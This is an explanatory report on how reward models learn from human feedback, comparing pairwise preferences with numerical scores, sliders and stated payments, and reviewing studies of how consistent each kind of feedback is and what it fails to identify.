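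Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, though they published no measurements of this. They also tested data free of human error by training one reward model on comparisons computed from the true reward and another on the true returns. On the robot tasks the comparisons worked much better, so they had an advantage there that didn't depend on human consistency. This was probably because the returns varied so widely in size that a network struggled to predict them. On Atari, where the researchers had already reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of data was consistently better.

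The method from these older experiments is still widely used. Reward models for language models typically learn from pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, as *GOPO* (2026) notes. These models are mostly for tasks such as writing poems where, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, there is no right answer to check. In robotics, *Robometer* (2026) trains general-purpose reward models by comparing videos of whole trajectories.

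### What more answers can't settle

Comparisons can't determine some features of the reward, no matter how many people make. Adding 5 to the return of every segment leaves the differences between returns unchanged, so the predicted choices don't change either. This is usually harmless, because the agent's options also stay in the same order.

Adding a constant to every reward does matter if the agent can decide when an episode ends. The robot in the corridor got +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so it could earn more by pacing than by walking to the door. If 2 is subtracted from every reward, the steps are worth −1 and −2.5. Comparisons between clips of equal length come out the same, but the robot now goes straight to the door to stop losing points. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem when they removed early endings from their tasks, but they did so because an ending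 can give away what the task is.

Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the reward. Many versions of the formula multiply the returns by a rationality coefficient β, which sets how closely choices follow the reward. Returns of 3 and 2 with a β of 1 give a 73% chance of choosing the option with the higher return, and so do returns of 30 and 20 with a β of 0.1. The unknown scale rarely causes trouble, because multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change which policy is best.

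The omission of preference strength is more serious. Each answer records only which segment the person preferred, so the formula can recover how much better it was only from how often people disagree with each other or with themselves. If they choose the upright path over the tilted one 73% of the time, the difference in return is 1, and if they choose it 95% of the time, the difference is about 3.

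Noisy comparisons can therefore reveal more about the reward than perfect ones, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Judges who never make a mistake always pick the better segment, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 100, so their choices show only the order of the segments. The fitted differences in reward then depend on technical settings that stop them from growing for ever.

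Knowing how people rank the outcomes is enough if the agent can pick the outcome it wants, but not if chance plays a part. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves this with a gamble, assuming that people judge a segment by its summed reward. A safe action gives 0, and a risky action either loses 10 or wins some amount, with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is more than 10. But a consistent judge ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss whether the win is worth 1 or 1,000, so the agent can't tell from these answers whether to gamble.

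In theory, the pattern of people's errors can reveal how much better one option is than another. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states that if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and they see everything relevant and give unlimited answers, their comparisons determine every return up to an added constant, and therefore the best policy. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact pattern of the errors. It also requires many answers about every pair, while real datasets mostly have one. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs.

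People also make errors for reasons other than close calls. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in reward, multiplied by how much attention the person pays, plus a default leaning towards one side. A 73% preference has log-odds of 1. That could come from a difference of 1 with full attention, a difference of 4 with a quarter of the attention, or no difference and a habit of picking the clip on the left. The paper proves that choice frequencies alone can't separate these explanations, and neither more data of the same kind nor a larger reward model would help.

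One method for training language models, GOPO, updates the policy using only the order of the predicted rewards and ignores their size. This avoids treating the sizes as more precise than they are, but it can't recover information that people never gave.

### How the worse option can win

Casper and colleagues give an example in which comparisons favour the worse option. The person always sees option A as worth 1. Option B is worth 10 in 40% of cases, and in the other 60% the person overlooks its value and sees it as 0. B is better because it averages 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a reward model that can't tell the two kinds of case apart learns to give A the higher reward. The comparisons would be the same if B were worth 1,000 in the good cases. Casper and colleagues conclude that comparisons favour policies with high median performance over policies with a high average.

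A reward model trained on honest scores would get this right, because it would learn averages of 1 for A and 4 for B. Surprisingly, comparisons from a less consistent judge would also put B ahead. If the judge makes mistakes at the Bradley–Terry rate, B wins almost every time it looks like 10 and 27% of the time it looks like 0, because mistakes are common when the gap is only 1. Overall, B wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.27 ≈ 56% of the time. The reward model then prefers B, but it estimates the difference at about 0.25, when the true average difference is 3.

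The same thing happens when the variation is between people. Suppose 70 out of 100 people prefer answer A by 1 point and the other 30 prefer answer B by 10 points. If they all choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 51% of the comparisons, although B is better by 2.3 points on average. Once someone is nearly certain to choose B, a stronger preference adds almost no wins for B. *The Sign Estimator* describes how the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

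When people disagree, the reward also depends on which options they compare. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard fit ranks each response by its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival, a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, which averages 70%. B therefore gets the highest reward, even though most people prefer A to B, and A would get it if C were removed.

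Halpern and colleagues also report that, in the worst case, the trained policy falls further behind the best possible one as people choose more consistently. When people's choices follow their own rewards closely, the best policy can be better for the group by a factor that grows at least in proportion to β. No method that gets a single comparison from each person avoids this kind of growth.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

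Comparisons are ordinal, meaning they show which of two responses to a prompt is better but not by how much. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm can always find the best model from such data alone. They argue that developers of language models should instead collect cardinal data, which measure how much better one response is than the other.

The proof uses two language models that differ on only two prompts, say a medical question and a request for a poem. The first model answers the medical question better, and the second writes the better poem. Two developers agree on both of these judgements, but one cares more about the medical question and prefers the first model overall, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers the second. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm has to give them both the same model, and one developer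 gets the model they like less. Further comparisons of the same kind don't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

Such trade-offs are common in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test prompts while they trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model instead of a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it began.

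The proof treats each answer as free of error, so it doesn't rule out learning the strength of a preference from choice frequencies. Whitfill and Slocum give other arguments against doing so. They point out that real datasets rarely repeat a pair. They also note that almost everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both pairs produce frequencies near 100%, though the better medical advice matters far more than the corrected spelling.

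They also point out that the strengths people reported don't follow the bell-like logistic curve that they say Bradley–Terry implies. This argument is weaker, because the formula's assumption is about the errors people make on a given pair, not about how strengths vary from one pair to another.

Their remedy is to ask labellers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. If the answer is w, the loss for that pair is

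(r(better) − r(worse) − w)².

Suppose someone would pay $5 to get one response instead of another, and the model puts the difference at 3. The squared-error loss is 4, so training keeps widening the gap. The Bradley–Terry loss for the same gap is only 0.05, so training barely widens it further. Whitfill and Slocum prove that their method always finds the best model if there are enough answers and money measures value accurately.

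Five labellers gave more than 25,000 of these judgements about chatbot responses. They said informally that naming a sum added 6–10% to the time each pair took. On pairs held back from training, a model trained on the sums predicted them with 56% lower squared error than a model trained only on choices. So the sums contain information that the choices miss, and a model can learn it. But the test favoured the first model, since only that model had been trained on sums.

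The results of further training are more mixed:

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on stated payments |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the model that the labeller prefers overall | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Ranks a new pair of responses correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with each pair weighted by its stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

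The first row is the most direct test of the theory. Labellers chose between two models that differed on just three prompts, few enough for a person to weigh up. Choices alone led to the right model in 83% of the 401 cases. Choices and payments led to different models in only 48 cases, and in those the payments were right far more often. However, Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded one that looked promising, which may have made the result look better than it should.

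The other rows come from ordinary chatbot training. As intended, the model trained on payments did better than the model trained on choices on the pairs people cared about, and worse on matters of style. But both models ranked new pairs barely better than chance, and the type of data made less difference than a setting that controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. With a looser setting, the payment model ranked 65% of pairs correctly and the choice model 50%, while with a tighter one both ranked 34% correctly.

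In a separate simulation, an artificial judge reported exactly how much better one response was than another, and a model trained on these differences earned 50% more reward than one trained on the judge's choices. This is good evidence that strength of preference is worth knowing, but it does not show whether people can report it accurately.

### Is money a fair measure?

The labellers stated what they would pay but didn't actually pay it, and people tend to name higher sums when the money isn't real. Economists call this gap hypothetical bias, and Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 77 studies of it in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*. Whitfill and Slocum, however, rely on earlier findings that stated and real payments are not very different.

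Exaggeration causes problems when people overstate some values more than others. Overstating everything by the same factor would leave the best policy unchanged, because it only multiplies all rewards by a constant. But someone might name a generous sum for better medical advice because it seems the responsible thing to say, and give an honest figure for a better poem. The model would then learn the wrong trade-off between the two, defeating the purpose of the payments.

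The method also needs $5 to mean the same thing from every labeller. To stop labellers who state large sums from dominating, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's sums by how widely they vary. This can also remove real differences. If one labeller judged mostly medical answers and another mostly poems, the division would make a typical medical improvement count about as much as a typical improvement to a poem. This should average out if each person judges thousands of randomly assigned pairs, but not if labellers are specialists.

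The proof concerns a single developer's preferences, but the labellers said how much money a better answer was worth to them, not to the developer. In a small check, labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

### What comparisons can still do

The impossibility proof covers only comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. A question that compares across prompts, such as "Which would you rather improve, the medical answer or the poem?", would distinguish the two developers. Such comparisons are normal in robotics. The clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments usually started from different situations, so people were also comparing the situations.

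Even when the judge makes no mistakes, comparisons can show how much better one outcome is than another if some of the options are gambles. On a scale where a spilled mug is worth 0 and a perfect delivery is worth 10, a slow delivery is worth 7 if a person finds it exactly as good as a 70% chance of a perfect delivery and a 30% chance of a spill. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of this kind determine the returns of complete trajectories up to an added constant and a change of scale, which is all an agent needs to choose the best policy. However, finding the point where the person is indifferent takes several questions, and people have to think about probabilities.

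Asking each person for more than one comparison also helps. A single comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent group from one that is strongly and evenly divided, since both produce a 50% result. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such groups apart, under fairly mild conditions.

Whitfill and Slocum have shown that a common way of using comparisons loses information that developers need, though their first test suggests that the loss is often small. A numerical replacement must not add more error than it removes. How much error a finer answer can contain and still be an improvement depends on the noise and on how many answers people give.

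### Sliders and other middle ways

A person can also compare two attempts and indicate how much better one is, without having to give a number. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two robot trajectories with a slider between them. The middle of the slider meant no preference, and each end meant a strong preference for the trajectory on that side.

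A slider answer can narrow the possible weights further than a choice between two paths, as the mug example shows. One path had an uprightness of 1.0 and a closeness to the table of 0.2, and the other had 0.5 and 0.9. The difference in reward per step is 0.5 times the weight on uprightness minus 0.7 times the weight on closeness. If the person chooses the upright path, the robot learns that this difference is positive, so the weight on uprightness must be more than 1.4 times the weight on closeness. Many pairs of weights still fit. With an exact slider answer, the robot would also learn the size of the difference and could rule out every pair that doesn't produce it.

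The robot can't interpret the slider's position, though, without a model of how the person uses it. Wilde and colleagues assume that the position is proportional to the difference in reward until the slider reaches the end. Some people move it to the end for a moderate difference, while others save the end for the largest difference they can imagine, so the algorithm estimates this habit along with the weights and allows for random error in the position. Casper and colleagues count the need to model each annotator as a drawback of sliders.

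Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with a choice between "A", "B" and "about equal". In a driving simulation with 284 artificial users, they measured how well the learned weights matched the true ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. After 20 well-chosen questions, the slider raised the match from 0.77 to 0.86. Slightly wrong weights often lead to the same choice, so behaviour improved less, with the robot's best trajectory going from 97% to 100% of the possible reward.

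They then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a real robot had to serve a drink the way each person liked. After ten answers, the algorithm predicted people's later slider positions significantly better if it had learned from the slider, but people did not like the resulting trajectories significantly more. Participants found the slider slightly harder to use than the three buttons and no more expressive. Their answers were also much noisier than those in the simulation. The researchers had given the artificial users an error of 0.1 on a slider running from −1 to 1, but assumed 0.35 for real people after pilot tests.

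The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss doesn't handle slider answers well. *Tournesol* (2021), which describes a platform where volunteers compare videos with a slider, points out that an answer in the exact middle has no effect under its version of the loss. The loss therefore ignores the useful information that the volunteer judged the two videos equally good.

Work on language models has mostly used a few fixed grades, such as "slightly better" and "much better". *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss by the grade, so that a strong preference counts like several weak ones. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, this scored 92.7, much better than the plain loss and about as well as training on ratings of single responses (93.0). Training on the ratings first and then on the graded comparisons gave the best result, 93.7. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) still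 uses the multiplied loss.

The multiplication is a rule of thumb that doesn't explain how people choose a grade. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead treats the grades as ordered bands and estimates where each one begins. Its models predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time, though being within one level is a lenient standard on a short scale.

Researchers may even be able to infer the strength of a preference without asking about it. People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better, so a quick answer suggests a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models on this signal. Since some people read more slowly than others, it compares response times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from the same annotator, and uses only the order of the times.

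## Are people more consistent when they compare than when they score?

Researchers often prefer comparisons because they expect people to give them more consistently than scores. Researchers who measured this found mixed results.

The question is hard partly because "consistent" can mean that people agree with themselves on a second viewing, with each other, or with the truth. People can agree with each other and all make the same mistake, and researchers can check judgments against the truth only on tasks with a known answer.

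### Seven tasks for a crowd

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They randomly assigned the 100 participants in each experiment to give either numbers or comparisons. In one experiment, some people typed in the distance between two cities, while others saw two pairs of cities and chose the pair that was further apart.

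To measure both groups the same way, the researchers turned each person's numbers into comparisons. If someone typed 400 miles for one pair of cities and 600 for the next, that counted as choosing the second pair. A tie counted as half an error.

In the table, "error" means disagreement with the known answer for the five tasks that have one. For taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, it means how often participants disagreed with each other.

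| Task | Error with comparisons | Error with scores turned into comparisons | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines for a product | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Judging the area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
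| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating the relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons did better than scores on every task, but the size of the advantage varied widely. When people typed in distances, their estimates put the pairs of cities in the right order barely more often than chance. For taglines the two methods were almost equal, perhaps because much of the disagreement came from differences in taste, which neither method removes.

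The times cover the whole task. People who compared saw the questions in pairs and may have had fewer answers to give, so the table doesn't show that a single comparison is faster than a single score.

Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by scoring both in their heads and checking which number is higher. If they did, scores couldn't do worse than comparisons, as they do here, because anyone can work out an order from a list of numbers and, by a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add information. Someone may have little idea how many miles separate Chicago and Denver, yet can picture a map and see at once that they are further apart than Boston and New York. To give a number, that person also needs a sense of what a mile looks like on the map, and may apply it differently from one question to the next.

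These errors come from misjudgements that vary from one answer to the next. A consistent bias wouldn't cause them, because a person who doubles every distance still puts the distances in the right order. Ties probably add to the errors, since someone who counts five spelling mistakes in each of two paragraphs is given half an error even if they had a hunch about which was worse.

Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five people at a time on three of the tasks, this time leaving the numbers unchanged. For distances, estimates based on comparisons had about half the squared error of those based on numbers (0.17 against 0.33, on a common scale). For spelling mistakes, the two were nearly equal (0.36 and 0.35), although individual comparisons contained fewer errors. A number carries more information than a choice, which can make up for some extra noise. The paper includes a theorem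 about how much.

### The same robot clips, shown twice

Yu and colleagues tested whether a finer rating scale makes people less consistent with themselves. They showed 90 crowdworkers 100 three-second clips of a robot arm reaching for a button, then showed them the same clips again without telling them. Half of the participants rated each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Participants did not compare clips with each other.

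The raw percentages are hard to compare because some kinds of agreement are more likely than others to happen by chance. If every answer were equally likely, two binary scores would match half the time. Two scores from 0 to 10 would match exactly about 9% of the time and be within two points of each other about 40% of the time. The last column of the table shows where people's agreement falls on a scale from chance to perfect agreement.

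| Kind of agreement | Observed | By chance, if all answers are equally likely | Progress from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, same answer | 76.3% | 50% | 53% |
| 0 to 10, same answer | 25.2% | 9% | 18% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% | 44% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% | 63% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the finer scale is no longer at a disadvantage if small mismatches are allowed. After adjusting for chance, the 0-to-10 scores come out ahead in the last row. But a two-point margin is generous, since it counts a 4 and a 6 as the same answer when one may be a mild complaint and the other mild approval. The chance figures are also rough, because chance agreement depends on how often a person gives each answer. For example, someone who randomly calls 80% of clips good both times will agree with themselves 68% of the time.

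The whole study took almost as long with binary scores (29 minutes and 22 seconds on average) as with the 0-to-10 scale (29 minutes and 56 seconds).

Many people's standards drifted between the two viewings. When scoring the same clips again, 74 of the 90 participants changed their average by more than 0.5 points on the 0-to-10 scale or 0.05 on the binary one. Of these, 48 became more generous and 26 became stricter. The change was statistically significant for 27 of the 45 people using the finer scale and 15 of the 45 giving binary answers. An algorithm that treats an early 6 and a late 6 as equal will learn the wrong reward from such people. Comparisons avoid most of this problem because the person judges both clips at about the same time and by the same standard.

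People also differed more in how they used the finer scale. On average, a person's pattern of scores differed significantly from those of 84% of the other people using the 0-to-10 scale, compared with 58% for binary scores.

Even so, Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the finer and coarser scores reflected good behaviour, as measured by values calculated from the task's true reward.

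### Rescaling each person's scores

If people differ mainly in how they use the scale, an algorithm may be able to correct for the difference. Yu and colleagues designed a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) to do this. It assumes that each person has one range of scores for behaviour they like and another for behaviour they don't, and it tries to find the two ranges from the scores alone, so a 7 from someone who mostly gives 9s may be treated as criticism.

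STEADY starts by dividing a person's first 20 scores into a positive group and a negative group, by whether they are above that person's average. It then tries each new score in both groups and keeps it in the one that leaves the groups further apart. If the score could belong to either group, STEADY also swaps borderline scores between them to reduce the overlap.

Finally, it gives each score a weight, which is larger for scores that lie beyond their own group's average, on the side away from the other group, and smaller for scores between the two groups. The learning algorithm receives this weight, with a plus or minus sign, instead of the original score.

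The researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback and ran each one ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on 0-to-10 scores with STEADY averaged 4.2 more than agents trained on binary scores and 5.1 more than agents trained on the raw 0-to-10 scores with 5 subtracted. Without filtering, therefore, the finer scale produced slightly worse results than the binary one.

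Two simpler filters did not help. One treated every score above 5 as positive, and the other compared each score with the person's recent average. The second did worst of all, so STEADY's advantage can't come just from adapting the cut-off to the person. The results are encouraging, but they come from one easy task, and different people gave the binary scores and the finer-scale scores.

### Teaching a robot with stars or choices

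*Interactive Robot Task Learning* (Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, 2022) tested scores against comparisons. Thirty people taught Pepper, a humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Some gave each attempt one to five stars, while the others watched two attempts and chose the better one. Training ended after five successful attempts in a row or 80 attempts in total.

The robot first got the ball into the cup on its 19th attempt on average with comparisons, and on its 36th with star ratings. It also succeeded more often with comparisons, on 30% of attempts compared with 18%. However, the two groups' questionnaire answers did not differ significantly on effort, ease of use or satisfaction.

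The two groups' robots used different learning algorithms, so the algorithm might have caused the gap. To check this, the researchers replaced the people with cameras that measured how close the ball came to the cup. The star-rating algorithm then had the higher hit rate, 25% against 19%. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that people gave better feedback when they compared than when they gave star ratings.

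That is probably right, though the study didn't measure consistency directly. The cameras gave the star-rating algorithm exact distances, whereas people had only five levels. The human scores may have been worse partly because they captured less detail, not only because people scored inconsistently.

Interviews after the experiment suggest that scores were also less consistent because people's standards drifted. Several people said they first gave five stars when the ball came close to the cup, but after the first hit they gave five stars only for hits. Nobody who compared attempts reported changing their strategy. A near miss could get five stars early on and three later, so the algorithm received a lower reward for the same movement. Such a change affects comparisons much less, because one near miss can still be better than another even if both would now get fewer stars.

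### The same experts, both ways

In these studies, different people gave each kind of feedback. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked the same people for both in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, scored 50 paintings in their genre from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and use of colour. Two days later they began comparing pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities.

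The study mainly measured how much the experts agreed with one another. Zhao and colleagues converted the scores into comparisons and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.37 for direct comparisons and 0.31 for converted scores. All five experts agreed on 42% of direct comparisons and 29% of converted ones.

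The experts used the scale very differently, even though they could consult reference paintings for each level at any time. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time.

Comparisons had a modest advantage, which the design may have exaggerated. The experts compared the paintings after studying and scoring each one. Scoring 50 paintings on five levels also produces many ties, which can look like disagreement after the conversion. Comparisons took the experts about 108 hours and scores took 7, because there are many more pairs than paintings.

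*HelpSteer2-Preference* also collected both kinds of feedback from the same people, on pairs of chatbot responses. Annotators scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. The scores and comparisons were closely correlated (0.90), though annotators may have made their comparisons fit the scores they had just given. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases, because they could see differences that a five-point scale was too coarse to record.

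Agreement figures for comparisons also depend on what researchers discard. In this dataset, annotators' agreement was 0.49 on a version of kappa that penalises larger disagreements more heavily. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying answers and the pairs on which people disagreed most or had no clear overall preference.

### When scores hold their own

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) found little difference in consistency between the two methods. Sixteen students scored 800 machine translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared them in pairs. Each group saw some items twice. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

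People agreed with themselves somewhat more when they compared than when they scored (0.51 against 0.40), but the difference was not statistically significant with so few participants. Their agreement with each other was almost the same, at 0.24 for comparisons and 0.23 for scores.

After a simple correction, people agreed more on scores than on comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues subtracted each person's average from their scores and divided the result by how widely that person's scores varied. If one person scores three translations 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, their corrected scores are identical. The correction raised agreement between people to 0.28. The researchers had no similar correction for comparisons. Reward models trained on the corrected scores also predicted translation quality better than those trained on comparisons, although both predicted it fairly poorly.

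Rescaling scores to correct for how generous each person is works only if people put the items in a similar order. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports on three annotators whose average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and whose scores had pairwise correlations of only 0.17 to 0.18. Correlation ignores differences in generosity, so this is roughly the most agreement that rescaling could recover. Agreement was 0.01, practically the level of chance, on a measure that counts those differences as disagreement.

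A person's scores can stay steady over time even when different people's scores disagree, so repeating questions to the same person doesn't test whether people agree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of language-model responses on five-point scales and rated some of the pairs again after a substantial delay. Their second ratings differed from their first by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average, but the correlation between different annotators' ratings ranged from 0.69 for the form of the responses to 0.45 for their meaning.

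### Do scores and comparisons measure the same thing?

If scores and comparisons differed only in how noisy they are, they should favour the same response once enough people had answered. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of language-model responses. One group of 13 people scored each response from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the pairs. The researchers combined several people's answers for each pair into a verdict, either a win for one response or a tie, and counted how often the two groups' verdicts matched.

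The two groups' verdicts matched in 40.6% of pairs, when about 33% would match by chance given how often each group gave each verdict. Most of the mismatches, though, were pairs where one group had a tie and the other did not. The two groups picked opposite winners in only 14% of all pairs. Where both picked a winner, they agreed about two times in three.

Some of the mismatch is noise in close cases. Bansal and colleagues found that the two responses' scores were closer together when the groups picked opposite winners than when they agreed. But people's explanations suggest that the groups also judged by different criteria. In one case, those who compared the responses liked one for being dense and found the other dull, while those who scored them marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

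The difference between scoring and comparing also affects how reward models perform in tests. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on a language model's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference model's, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people scored the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained model. A developer who uses comparisons for both training and testing may therefore overestimate the advantage of training on them.

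### Hard scales, near-ties and long clips

Comparisons help most when people have no firm scale in mind, which fits the large gap for distances between cities. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the advantage of comparisons was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, which are hard to define, and smallest for the use of colour. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) reports similar findings from research on machine translation and on teachers' marking.

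The advantage shrinks when the two options are nearly equal. Kreutzer and colleagues' participants had trouble choosing between similar translations, and some of Hindemith and colleagues' participants complained that the robot's two movements looked the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own questions and judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They chose the same side again 74% of the time when they had first called one response "much better", but 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only 29 cases. Many training sets have only one judgment per pair, so an algorithm can't distinguish a firm choice from one that the person might have reversed three days later.

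Agreement on comparisons can depend as much on the chosen pairs as on the people judging them. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), participants judged which of two images better matched its own caption, and the majority was right every time. The paper attributes their high consistency partly to the wide difference in quality within many of the pairs.

Comparing is also harder when people can't take in both options at once. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) studied preferences between spoken responses, which people have to hear one after the other. In 23% of trials, they went back to the first clip after hearing the second. The paper recommends scores on a continuous scale for audio, because researchers can adjust them afterwards if people favour the most recent clip. They can't adjust a single either-or choice in this way. Long robot videos probably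 cause the same difficulty, since people have to remember the first attempt while watching the second. Even in the cup-and-ball task, where the swings are short, people who compared attempts pressed replay more often than people who gave stars.

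## When does a coarse but steady answer teach more than a fine but noisy one?

People are often more consistent when comparing than when scoring, but a comparison has only two possible answers. Whether the added consistency makes up for the lost detail depends on how noisy each kind of answer is.

### Two models of an answer

Suppose a person watches two coffee deliveries, worth v₁ and v₂ to them. In the simplest model of scoring, each score is the delivery's true value plus a random error, and the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation (typical error size) σ.

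In the matching model of comparison, the person senses the difference v₁ − v₂ plus a random error of typical size τ, and picks the first delivery if the result is positive. The algorithm receives only the sign of this noisy difference. Statisticians call this the Thurstone model, and it behaves much like the Bradley–Terry model.

If people compared two deliveries by scoring each in their heads, the errors of the two scores would combine, and τ would be √2 × σ, or about 1.41σ. Experiments by Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare this way, so τ can be smaller.

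Fisher information measures how precisely an answer lets us estimate an unknown number, here the gap Δ = v₁ − v₂. For a direct measurement, it is 1 divided by the squared noise. Information from independent answers adds up, and with many answers the best estimate has a squared error of about 1 divided by the total. The difference between two scores measures the gap with a noise of 1.41σ, so the pair contributes 1/(2σ²).

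For a comparison, the information depends on how fast the probability p of choosing the first item changes as the gap changes:

information = (change in p per unit of gap)² / (p(1 − p)).

When the items are equal, p is 0.5 and changes by 0.399/τ per unit of gap, so the information is (0.399/τ)² / 0.25 ≈ 0.64/τ². Seeing the noisy difference itself would give 1/τ², so the comparison keeps 64% of the information. Kipnis and Duchi (2017) proved in *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* that no yes-or-no answer about a measurement with bell-curve noise can keep more than this. Replacing such measurements therefore takes at least 1.57 times as many yes-or-no answers.

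The share of information that a comparison keeps falls quickly as the gap between the two items grows. When the gap is three times τ, the person picks the better item 99.9% of the time, and the comparison keeps only 1.5%. The answer is predictable and would almost always be the same for a gap twice as large, so it reveals little about the gap's size.

### The break-even point

One comparison is more informative than two scores when its information exceeds 1/(2σ²). The break-even figures in the last column were calculated for this report from the two models and are not a published result.

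| Gap divided by comparison noise | Better item chosen | Information kept | Comparison beats two scores if its noise is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 1.13 × score noise |
| 1 | 84% | 44% | 0.94 × score noise |
| 2 | 98% | 13% | 0.51 × score noise |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% | 0.17 × score noise |

Suppose scores and comparisons both have noise of 2 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and the true values of two deliveries are 6.5 and 6. Measuring the gap with a standard error of half a point takes about 26 comparisons or 64 scores. If the true values are 8 and 2, the same precision still takes 64 scores but roughly 1,100 comparisons. Even then, the estimate would depend on the one or two times the person picked the worse delivery.

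A steadier judge doesn't solve this problem, because their answer is even more predictable. If the gap is more than about 1.1 times the score noise, one comparison teaches less than two scores at any level of comparison noise.

So far this section has been about measuring how much better one item is than another. If the algorithm only needs to know which item is better, a comparison works better than two scores whenever τ is below 1.41σ, however large the gap between the items. The spelling task of Shah and colleagues fits this. Estimates based on scores had a slightly smaller squared error, but estimates based on comparisons ranked the paragraphs better, with a rank correlation of 0.28 against 0.13. The size of the gap matters when an agent has to give up one improvement for another, which is why Whitfill and Slocum could prove that knowing only which items are better doesn't always identify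 the best model.

The same calculation shows that a noisy slider, which asks how much better one item is, can be useful when the items clearly differ but is wasted effort when they are close. For near-equal items, the stated strength is more informative than the choice alone if its noise is less than 1.25τ. That limit rises to 2.8τ when the gap between the items is 2τ, and to more than 8τ when the gap is 3τ.

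The break-even point depends on how long each answer takes. The table's limits apply when a comparison takes as long as two scores, as it might when the person has to watch two clips. If a comparison takes only as long as one score, the noise limits rise by a factor of 1.41, so a comparison of near-equal items can have 1.6 times the noise of a score and still teach as much. If it takes as long as three scores, that limit falls to 0.92 times the noise of a score.

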